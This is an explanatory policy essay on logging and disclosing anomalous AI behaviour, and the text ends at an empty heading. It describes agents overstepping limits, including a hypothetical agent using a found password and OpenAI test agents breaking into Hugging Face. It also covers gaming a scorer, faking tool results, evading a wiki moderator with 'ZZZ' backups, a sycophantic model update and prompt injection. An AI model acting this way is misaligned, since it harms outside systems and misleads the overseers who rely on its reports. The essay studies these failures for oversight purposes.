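# Requiring large AI providers to log and disclose anomalous model behaviour

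## What is recorded when an AI model runs, and what a legal duty would add

A proposed duty to log and disclose anomalous model behaviour would require the companies that build, host and serve large AI models to keep records from which an investigator could reconstruct what a model did. They would also have to tell regulators, affected parties or the public when a model does something its operator did not expect and cannot yet explain. Companies already keep many such records and sometimes publish accounts of odd behaviour, but mostly by choice. A September 2026 explainer from CNA, a Singapore news outlet, found no broad duty of this kind in US law. According to the explainer, a developer that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may not have to report it to anyone unless the event also involves a data breach, affects investors, harms consumers or triggers an industry-specific rule. Lawmakers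 had been debating stronger controls since July 2026, when OpenAI said its AI agents had got past internal controls and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Three federal agencies issued guidance on handling such events in October 2026, but it is voluntary, as The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains.

The reason for a legal duty is that the company holding the record often has the most to lose from a candid account, so outsiders may learn what happened only if the company chooses to tell them. The duty would require the company both to keep the record and to disclose what happened.

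### Models and agents

A large AI model is a program that turns an input, usually text, into an output, one token at a time. A token is a number that stands for a word or part of a word. The output depends on the model's weights, which are the strengths of the connections between many layers of simple processing units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how the developer, the company that trains the model, sets the weights through training rather than by hand. The developer first runs the model over billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. It then refines the result with further training. One common method is reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards outputs it wants and penalises those it does not.

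A model on its own only produces output. An agent is a model run in a loop with tools that let it take actions, such as browsing the web, running code or sending messages. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, described the loop that his employer, OpenAI, uses in its coding agent Codex. The agent's software sends the model a body of text, the prompt. The model produces either a reply for the user or a request to use a tool, such as a command to read a file. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model produces a reply. One such turn can take hundreds of tool calls. The ordered record of a run, including its inputs, outputs, tool calls and results, is called a trajectory.

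Many current models also write out their working before they answer, because developers found that this improves results in mathematics, coding and science. This text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and the customer often sees only a summary of it. The trace can contain explicit evidence of misconduct. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a test in which an OpenAI agent's trace set out a plan to cheat by skipping the checks on its code. The paper also cites research in which the trace did not match the process that produced the answer, and other work in which penalising a model for writing out plans to cheat led it to hide the behaviour instead. An investigator would therefore want the trace, but should not treat it as a reliable account of why the model acted as it did.

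### One request from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, a grocery wholesaler uses an agent to manage its deliveries. The wholesaler is the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses a model in its own work. A clerk types that Tuesday's delivery is late and asks the agent to get it there by Friday.

The clerk's sentence is a small part of what reaches the model. The wholesaler's software adds standing instructions, a list of available tools, the agent's permissions, and any earlier conversation. The wholesaler can save all of this as a first record, but that record may not include everything the model receives. In Codex, Bolin explains, OpenAI's server arranges the parts and controls the content of the system message, the highest-priority class of instruction. A customer's complete copy of every outgoing request would therefore not include that message.

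The request now goes to the host, the cloud or platform company whose machines run the model. A host can log each call, but may do so only if asked. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs models for customers through its Bedrock service. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* lists the contents of each log entry: the time, the account, the caller's identity, the model, and the text of the request and response. This logging is off by default, so the wholesaler has no such log unless someone there turned it on. Once a customer turns it on, the entries are stored in the customer's own account, but calls made through some of the service's other entry points are not logged.

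When the developer is also the host, it may keep its own copy for a while. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers "zero data retention", under which the company does not store the customer's data unless the law requires it.

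When a Codex customer has zero retention, the full reasoning trace survives only if the customer saves an encrypted block that it cannot read. Codex receives this block with a readable summary of the trace, and sends the block back with the next request so that the model can continue where it left off. Bolin writes that OpenAI keeps the decryption key for these customers but none of their data. Both companies would therefore have to cooperate to read the full trace later.

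At the wholesaler, the model first outputs a request to look up the delivery, and the software runs the lookup and returns the result. The carrier's website rejects a change of date. The agent then searches the clerk's mailbox and finds an old message containing a carrier employee's password. In its next tool call, it logs in with that password, which nobody told it to do, and moves the delivery to Friday.

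The wholesaler's software can record each of these steps. The carrier's system records only that an employee's account logged in and changed a booking, and it may contain nothing to suggest that an AI model was involved. An executive of the security company Mitiga makes the general point in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* When a vendor hosts the agent, the vendor holds the trajectory, while the operators of the systems the agent touched keep those systems' audit logs. He advises companies to treat an agent's own account of its conduct as a claim and to look for evidence in the receiving system's logs. His firm sells security services, but the advice holds up in the wholesaler's case. The final message to the clerk accurately says that the delivery will arrive on Friday, but it doesn't mention that the agent used an employee's account to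 change the booking, which is the only part that matters to the carrier.

The text that the model works from is no substitute for a log either. A model can take in only so much at once, so when a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, part of it encrypted. The original detail is then lost unless the software has saved it somewhere else. When several agents share work, a log of each agent's own model and tool calls also misses the messages they pass to one another. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, therefore lists those messages as a separate place to record. It also lists permissions separately. A record of permissions would matter a good deal to the carrier, since it bears on whether the wholesaler had let the agent use any login it came across.

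An investigator often cannot find out what happened by running the request again. A model may produce different outputs under similar conditions, which participants in a May 2026 workshop held by the US standards agency NIST named as an obstacle to investigating incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The mailbox and the carrier's website will also have changed, and the model itself may have changed while keeping the same name. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) presents *TRACE*, a tool for auditing agents that stores both the model name the researcher requested and the name the provider sent back, because a requested name may not correspond to one stable model. A record made at the time is therefore much more useful than a promise to investigate later.

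### Why a developer may have no explanation

When ordinary software misbehaves, a programmer can usually trace the action to a line of code. A model's behaviour comes from its weights, which contain no readable instruction such as "use any password you find". A developer can therefore confirm that a model did something without knowing why. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the inner workings of models as "poorly understood".

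Some strange behaviour has a plain cause. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began mentioning an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. According to Ezell and colleagues, the company attributed this to a change in Grok's standing instructions, which are ordinary text that anyone with access can read.

Behaviour that arises in training is harder to trace. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a harmless example. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI measured the rise then but saw no cause for alarm. Some months later, with GPT-5.4, the habit had grown, and a second analysis found it concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot. That option accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin".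 OpenAI then compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage a nerdy style had favoured outputs with those words. The habit had also spread to responses outside the Nerdy setting. OpenAI's explanation is that later training can reinforce a rewarded quirk, particularly when developers reuse a model's own outputs as training material. By the time the company found the cause, it had already begun to train GPT-5.5, and it had to add an instruction to Codex to limit mentions of goblins.

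No log of a single conversation would have contained that explanation. The conversations showed what the model wrote and under which setting, and OpenAI needed a great many of them to see the pattern. The cause was in the training records, which only OpenAI had. This is why Ezell and colleagues want developers to log what agents do and also keep a history of changes to training data, training methods and surrounding software for each version of a model. Their advice seems right, although such records will not always provide an answer. OpenAI had all the records it needed and a strong interest in its own product, and it still took months to explain a verbal tic. A similar delay would be more serious with an agent that logs in to other companies' systems.

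### Logging, reporting and public disclosure

A law would have to treat logging, reporting and public disclosure separately, though people discussing "transparency" tend to conflate them. Logging means making a time-stamped record as events happen and keeping it inside the company. Reporting means sending an account of a particular event to an authority or to someone the event affected. Public disclosure means publishing an account that anyone can read.

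The wholesaler could keep a log, report the incident or publish an account of it without doing the other two. If its software saves the whole trajectory but nobody opens the file, the log is complete, yet anyone who finds the old message can still use the carrier's password. If the software saved nothing, the clerk might still wonder how the date had changed, and the manager might write to tell the carrier that the agent appeared to have used an employee's account. The carrier could then change the password, but without a log it could not learn where the agent found it or whether this was the first time. Or the manager might not write to the carrier, and instead publish a post on the company's website about the risks of automation, without naming anyone. Thousands of people could read it, but the carrier might never recognise itself, no regulator would have received anything, and there would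 still be no trajectory to examine.

In its goblin article, OpenAI publicly disclosed behaviour that harmed nobody and, as far as the article shows, triggered no legal duty. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant, was more serious because a malicious email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it, and public advisories describe it. Ezell and colleagues point out that the advisories omit what an investigator would need to see why the assistant complied, including its logs and reasoning traces.

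Under one proposal, the developer or deployer would keep the full log, including users' messages and other sensitive material, and give it to investigators on request. The report would include only a redacted version of the log, or the parts that contain no private information. This makes the report safer to send, but an investigator who asks for the full log months later will get it only if the company has kept it.

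Any law on the subject therefore has to settle four questions, all of which arise in the late delivery example. The first is what a company must record, which could be only the clerk's sentence and the reply, or also each tool call, the reasoning trace and the permissions in force. The second is which company must record it, since the wholesaler can save the trajectory, the host can log the calls and only the developer has the training records. The third is who must be told, whether the carrier, a regulator or everybody. The fourth is what may stay secret, since a single file can hold the clerk's mail, a stranger's password and instructions that the developer would rather keep from its competitors.

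## How the AI incidents of 2026 were found and reported

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share models and datasets, disclosed that an intruder had got into part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the whole intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* adds that the company had gone to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

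Four dates matter for each incident: when it occurred, when someone detected it, when the people affected or an authority heard about it, and when an account became public. For the Hugging Face incident, even the first date takes some work to establish.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The agents came from a routine internal test. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August, the company was running ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. It was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model it did not intend to release. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

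Published accounts give start dates of 7, 8, 9 and 11 July because they date different events. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, begins its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) with the test runs that OpenAI launched from 7 July. OpenAI's report dates the agents' access to the public internet to 8 July. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. Hugging Face recovered those actions from the logs of a code sandbox (a separate environment for running programs) that the agent had used, so the earliest actions may not have touched Hugging Face's own systems.

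The best date for the break-in itself is 11 July. According to OpenAI's table of events, an agent first obtained confidential data from a Hugging Face production server at 04:38 that day, and an agent first ran a command on one at 16:07.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion quickly and, by its own account as METR relays it, cut the agents off on 13 July. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI didn't notice a problem in its own research systems until 19 July, when it received an alert about odd activity there.

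On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. In its own investigation, it had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies connected their investigations by comparing what each had found.

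OpenAI had earlier chances to catch this. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents getting internet access they should not have had. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an internal software server as a message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the server failed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

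Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed these signs and failed to act on them. That seems fair, and a shortage of logs does not explain the failure. OpenAI writes that responders identified the message board on 27 June, but that on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about it or understand its significance. Yet OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw in its server software on 6 July, the day after finding the compromise. Security teams have a settled routine for software flaws, but OpenAI seems to have had no equivalent for agents passing notes to one another. It now says it is defining which model behaviours staff must escalate and who decides what to do.

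According to the report, agents in an unrelated run had also used exposed user credentials to write files to Hugging Face on 26 May. OpenAI says it has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July intrusion.

### What METR could and could not establish

OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, work at its offices for six days. They had about 1,300 trajectories with full reasoning traces and a copy of the main message board. METR took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models that it values at roughly $400,000.

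METR found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model.

Hugging Face, working from the agents' actions, believed that they wanted to steal the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the answers the test expected, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. That belief appears in the agents' reasoning and messages, which OpenAI held, and Hugging Face could hardly have inferred it from a list of commands.

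METR could not reconstruct everything, partly because the records were incomplete. The trajectories had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing times within the time and computing power available. METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times. Recent entries disappeared from an agent's trajectory when its working environment reset, and an unknown share of the trajectories stop early. METR estimates it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. It doesn't know why a large fraction of the agents stopped at about the start of 12 July.

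Agents had also interfered with the evidence. METR found at least 96 trajectories, about 7% of the total, in which agents had faked the results of tool calls. The fakes it found were small and obvious tests, but more careful ones would be harder to spot. The copy of the message board may also be unreliable, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over systems that held the board. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the messages but cannot rule it out.

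Most trajectories were extremely long, so METR gave much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The agents made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and METR says it could not rule out that the agents were deliberately deceptive.

The terms of access imposed other limits. OpenAI restricted the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the agents' behaviour in May and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The agreed questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards or its internal investigation had worked, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, or how it had arisen in training. METR could not run the internal research model, because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident.

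OpenAI selected the first dataset, of about 285 trajectories, by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the dataset's limitations, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196 trajectories, which overlapped with the first.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it limited direct quotation of the agents' reasoning to 30 excerpts. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, these redactions contained nothing important to its conclusions. It also says it was aware while drafting and editing that the report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its judgement calls. METR stands by its conclusions, and the report shows no sign of softened findings on the main facts. Still, an investigator that needs the company's goodwill to be let in again is in an awkward position. Better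 logs would have supplied the missing times, but OpenAI would still have set the scope of the investigation.

### OpenAI's agents on DseWiki

Agents that identified themselves as OpenAI models found that they could edit DseWiki, a wiki for German-speaking software developers that had existed for about 25 years, and used it to pass one another answers to timed research questions. A volunteer moderated the wiki, whereas Hugging Face had a security team.

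On his weblog, Simon Willison dates the agents' first test edits, on a different wiki page, to 11 May and their first posts on DseWiki to 24 May. The moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and began cleaning up. Activity surged on 16 June. By 19 June agents had worked out that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and they made backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ". The agents stopped editing on 22 June, except for a last burst on 1 and 2 July. The Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, published its investigation on 4 September.

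The German wiki's moderator had spent weeks deleting the agents' edits by late August, so The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* can't be right that nobody noticed them until then. Outsiders recognised the significance of the edits much later, and the article may be right that this didn't happen until late August.

OpenAI publicly acknowledged the incident in early September. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668*, OpenAI disputed the word "hacking" and said it had not reviewed the researchers' report before publication. Willison presumes that OpenAI shut the agents down on 22 June. If it did so because of the wiki, somebody at the company knew about the incident more than ten weeks before the public did. But the runs may have finished on their own, which would have left the same records on the wiki.

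Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, asked whether OpenAI had answered the EU while stonewalling Congress.

Accounts of the episode give different totals. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) repeats the investigators' estimate of 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 names. The data the investigators released contain 14,591 archived revisions under 3,103 names. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) reports 13,661 edits after excluding three accounts flagged as human.

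The 3,103 names belong to fewer than 3,103 agents, because one agent could use several. In *The Mechanics of a Swarm*, Lütje (2026) estimated that there were about 876 separate runs, based on a fictitious calendar date that the test had assigned to each. Other assumptions gave a range of roughly 800 to 1,400. The edit counts are too low, because 59% of the agents' 35,555 attempts to save a page left no archived version, and no text survives from 1,246 deleted pages.

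Outsiders had trouble showing who was responsible, even with an unusually good public archive. Lütje found that 98.6% of the revisions came from internet addresses registered to Microsoft, but anyone can rent servers in Microsoft's cloud. Almost every edit came from a different address. More than 1,100 of the names contained "OpenAI", which is suggestive, but an impostor could have typed that too, so confirmation had to come from the company.

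Lütje also used the wiki operator's log of about 5.2 million requests, which includes attempts to read and edit pages. Readers of the log can tell that somebody requested a page, but not whether the page arrived or an agent used what was on it. The test's own messages and scores are missing. Lütje found no robust link between coordinating on the wiki and making progress through the questions, but without the scores nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the shared answers helped. The original investigators could not be sure whether the agents were being trained or tested.

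Murtuza's analysis shows how easily an outsider can misread such records. The first statistical test seemed to show strong coordination between agents, but it compared only pairs of edits by different agents, so it would have shown coordination in any data. The corrected test showed that edits close together in time tended to come from the same agent. This removes one piece of apparent evidence for coordination, but it doesn't contradict the messages in which agents plainly shared answers. Murtuza also found at first that none of the 5,217 recorded deletions matched a page, because page names were written differently in two of the released files. After he corrected for this, 3,969 matched.

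### Cases involving Medicare, Anthropic and Google

The wiki left public traces, but other cases depended more on what a company found and chose to pass on. An incident involving the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, took place on 18 June, but the Australian government was not told until 10 September.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six problem runs, or about one in 23,500, which it grouped into three incidents. Lütje notes that in these incidents, agents under evaluation had reached other organisations' real systems. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reported that Anthropic disclosed the incidents on 30 July and that the evaluations dated back to April. In October, Anthropic disclosed further cases involving 20 visa forms and a false tip to Philadelphia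 police. Google also had a case, from a test of its Gemini model in May.

Anthropic's review is the only one of these based on a known number of runs, so it is more informative than a single anecdote. Anthropic could do the review only because it still had its records from April.

### How long each step took

Times in the table are in calendar days, counted from the break-in on 11 July for Hugging Face and from the first posts on 24 May for DseWiki.

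| Case | From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Break-in, 11 July | Hugging Face cuts off access, 13 July | 2 |
| Hugging Face | Break-in, 11 July | Hugging Face publishes, 16 July | 5 |
| Hugging Face | Break-in, 11 July | Alert that starts OpenAI's investigation, 19 July | 8 |
| Hugging Face | Break-in, 11 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face, 20 July | 9 |
| Hugging Face | Break-in, 11 July | OpenAI publishes, 21 July | 10 |
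| DseWiki | First posts, 24 May | Moderator notices, 2 June | 9 |
| DseWiki | First posts, 24 May | Researchers publish, 4 September | 103 |
| Medicare portal | Incident, 18 June | Australian government told, 10 September | 84 |
| Anthropic's three incidents | Earliest evaluations, April | Anthropic publishes, 30 July | At least 91 |

OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it made the connection with the company, and told the public the next day. By then Hugging Face had already published, and law enforcement had a complaint about an unknown attacker, so OpenAI would have found it difficult to stay silent. The DseWiki delay was about ten times as long. The moderator had seen the edits within nine days, but nobody published an explanation for another 94 days.

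### The incidents that nobody has found

The table covers only incidents that became known. Nobody has a count of the ones that stayed hidden, so we can't tell what share of all incidents they make up. The delays in the table are probably shorter than those for incidents in general, because it leaves out incidents that are still undiscovered. For example, an event from May that is still undiscovered in October has already gone unreported for longer than any case listed.

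The cases are also a poor basis for ranking companies, because a developer that searches its old runs and publishes the results will appear to have more incidents than one that never looks. Anthropic's figure of one run in 23,500 covers only the runs it reviewed and the problems its reviewers could recognise, so it is not a valid estimate for ordinary customer use or for another company's agents.

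The known cases are probably incomplete. The Decoder reports that an earlier METR study documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. After the DseWiki investigation came out, other people started looking for similar traces. Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that researchers had found agents' activity on 12 more websites. A day later, Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described volunteers who were still finding new ones. The volunteers could find these traces because the agents had written on public pages. An agent that logs in to a private system leaves its traces where volunteers can't search, as the wholesaler's agent did with the carrier's bookings.

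## What counts as anomalous behaviour

Volunteers can't search private systems, so a legal duty would depend on companies to notice odd behaviour in their own records and report it. The law would have to define which behaviour counts, because how staff classify an event can affect who hears about it. In Global Security Mag's *Der von OpenAI nicht offengelegte Vorfall mit Agenten ist ein Zugangsproblem*, a security vendor claims that agents set up an unapproved message channel and that OpenAI at first classed the incident as an alignment problem. The vendor argues that because OpenAI didn't treat it as a security incident, the public learned of it only when outside researchers published their findings. Security vendors have a commercial interest in events being classed as security incidents, so the claim deserves some caution.

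### Four tests

Anomalous behaviour is model behaviour that departs from what the operator instructed or expected and that the operator cannot yet explain. The operator is whoever runs the model for the task, usually the developer during testing and the deployer afterwards.

Behaviour is uninstructed if nobody asked for it. The wholesaler's clerk asked for a delivery by Friday, and nobody told the agent to log in with a carrier employee's password. Behaviour is unexpected if it falls outside a measured baseline, a record of how often the model has done such things before. If the agent had arranged 10,000 deliveries without ever using someone else's login, the first such login would be unexpected. If it did so every week, the logins would be expected but still uninstructed. Behaviour is unexplained until someone finds its cause, and harmful if it leaves someone worse off, such as another customer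 whose delivery the carrier had to move.

The definition combines three of these tests. Behaviour is anomalous if it is unexplained and either uninstructed or unexpected. The behaviour need not be harmful, partly because a company may not learn about the harm until long afterwards.

Because of the word "yet", behaviour stops being anomalous once someone explains it, but the definition leaves open what counts as an explanation. The wholesaler's manager could see from the trajectory that the carrier's website had refused the change and that the agent had then found a password. That explains how the agent got in, but not why the model treated a stranger's password as something it could use. Japan's AI safety institute lists "unobservable decision rationales" among the things that existing incident procedures do not handle well. A workable legal standard might be that a company has found the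 cause when it can change one thing and show, over repeated runs, that the behaviour stops.

"Expected" is just as vague. The vendor TinyFish reported in a newsletter that six government agencies told organisations in May 2026 to assume that AI agents "may behave unexpectedly". If a rule covered only behaviour that operators didn't expect, an operator that followed this advice would have almost nothing to report. A measured baseline avoids that problem, but somebody has to choose what to measure. Participants in NIST's May workshop warned that ordinary network and identity monitoring may miss changes in a model's behaviour, according to ExecutiveGov. Somebody also has to choose how large a change must be to count. OpenAI measured the 175% rise in the use of "goblin" and decided that it didn't matter.

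### The federal definitions

The October 2026 guidance from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines a control incident mainly by whether the behaviour was uninstructed. According to the National Law Review, a control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit operator-imposed limits that define the task or ensure human oversight. A control near miss is an event that did not become an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

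In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the trouble, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system or its data is the target. The two overlap when an agent breaks into another company's servers, but the agencies also give examples that involve no hacking, such as an agent that moves physical machinery without authority, contacts outsiders or makes an unapproved payment.

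The wholesaler's agent would probably meet this definition. Nobody had forbidden it to use passwords it came across, but most employers would assume this wasn't allowed, and the word "implicit" covers such cases. Without that word, an operator could avoid having incidents by setting very few rules. But including it means a company has to decide after the event what its unwritten rules were, and the company may have a strong interest in the answer. "Significant" is similarly open to argument. This ambiguity is acceptable in voluntary guidance, but a law with penalties would need thresholds or worked examples.

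The agencies' definition requires neither harm nor surprise, so it covers much smaller events than a definition based on consequences would. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. That definition suits emergency planning but would be a poor trigger for routine reports, because it would leave out most of the small failures that might give warning of a large one.

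The most disputed part of the federal definition is its exclusion of actions directed by an attacker. An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. This excludes actions caused by prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. It also excludes actions caused by a backdoor, a hidden behaviour deliberately built into a model. The agencies treat both kinds of action as instructed by the attacker.

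This makes sense because different causes may need different investigations even when the visible result is similar, as Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* argues. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is also considering separate guidance for cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. Prompt injection could therefore fall outside the definition of a control incident and still have its own procedure.

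The line is hard to draw in practice. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises an article by an expert at the security company BeyondTrust, who points out that nobody usually knows an agent's intent at the moment of an incident. The investigator has an account, its permissions and a list of actions. The old message in the clerk's mailbox might have been an ordinary email, or an attacker might have planted it with an instruction to use the password. The carrier's records would look the same either way. If the duty to report depended on whether there was an attacker, a company could hold back its report while it looked for one, and it would benefit from finding one. A better rule would require companies to report what the agent did and let them add the cause later.

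The Mitiga executive who wrote in TechRadar objects that the agencies' guidance leaves out deployed systems and victims. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. According to The Vanguard USA, CISA singled out agents that are not yet deployed and have reduced safeguards. The executive counts roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions that four AI companies disclosed between July and October 2026, about half of which reached an outside party. None of the victims he lists was training or evaluating an agent at the time. He also complains that the guidance does not name identity systems among the layers to monitor, although a deployed agent acts through accounts and access tokens.

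He is right about the audience but slightly overstates his point about the victims. The agencies ask companies to notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised, including parties that were not its final target, and say the practices may also apply to deployers. But they give victims no advice on what to do themselves. Excluding prompt injection is the more serious gap for deployed systems, because a deployed agent spends much of its time reading emails and web pages written by strangers. If a legislature copied the definition into a compulsory rule, the rule would leave out one of the most likely ways for an ordinary customer's agent to go wrong.

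### The tests on hard cases

Applied to five difficult cases, the four tests give different answers.

| Case | Uninstructed? | Unexpected? | Unexplained? | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Yes | Less so by July, after similar conduct in May | Yes, when found | Yes |
| Prompt injection | Not by the federal definition | Depends on what the operator monitors | Until someone finds the planted text | Sometimes |
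| Sycophantic GPT-4o | Yes, though it broke no task limit | OpenAI had no measure for it | For about a week, then a tentative cause | A risk to some users |
| Faults in the service behind Claude | Yes, though it broke no task limit | Anthropic's evaluations missed it | For up to 38 days | Worse answers |
| Several agents interacting | Often not | Not for any one agent | Often | Yes, taken together |

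The Hugging Face break-in is harder to classify than it first seems. OpenAI never intended its models to attack other companies and had tried to contain them, as Just Security, a law and policy site, notes. But the agents were working on a task that OpenAI had given them, so only their method was uninstructed. Comparing their conduct with a baseline is also difficult. OpenAI's staff had seen agents use a message board and reach the internet in May, and a baseline that included those weeks would have made part of July's conduct look normal. A company would need to exclude known incidents from its baseline, because otherwise each escape would make the next one less likely to qualify for reporting.

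Some of Anthropic's incidents are harder to classify. TechRadar reports that a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left test machines connected to the live internet, while the models' instructions described an offline simulation. An agent that attacks a real server in a security test, after being told that everything around it is simulated, is arguably following instructions. The cause was fairly clear, but a rule that covered only uninstructed behaviour might miss the incident, even though the harm to the server's owner would be the same either way.

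### A model that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the evaluations used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because its standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it.

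By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It explained at first that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, might have combined badly. One of them rewarded the model for responses that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

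The flattery in OpenAI's model was not a control incident, because no agent escaped or exceeded an operator's limits on a task. It also could not be measured as unexpected, because OpenAI had no baseline for flattery. The best evidence before launch was that a few testers felt uneasy, which would not count under a rule based on measurements.

Whether the update was harmful depends on how one counts harm. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, acknowledged that such conversations can "cause distress" and put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT celebrated the hunger. Because the user was pretending, the example is evidence of a risk rather than an injury. But a small risk spread over so many people could easily do more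 damage than one agent's misuse of one password.

### Faults in the service behind Claude

The second company post-mortem, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), traces a decline in the quality of Claude's answers to three faults in the systems that ran the model, rather than in the model itself.

On 5 August 2025, a fault began sending some requests for Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of the model's requests at first. After a routine change on 29 August to how Anthropic spread traffic between servers, the share rose to 16% in the worst hour. A second fault in late August occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Because of a third fault, a shortcut for finding the most probable next tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results.

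Users complained from early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their complaints from the usual ones. Its evaluations didn't capture the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. The third fault appeared and disappeared depending on unrelated factors, including whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. The company's privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to see.

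A reporting rule should cover the behaviour of the system that customers use and leave the cause to the investigation. It should therefore include this fault, even though the model's weights did not cause it. A customer who receives a Thai greeting in the middle of an English answer cannot tell whether the weights or the servers produced it, and Anthropic itself took about a week to identify the fault.

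The case also shows that repairing a fault doesn't explain it. Anthropic could not reproduce the third fault on Sonnet 4, but withdrew the change there as a precaution. The repair was sensible, but under the standard suggested above, the company could not show that the fault existed on that model.

### Harm from several agents together

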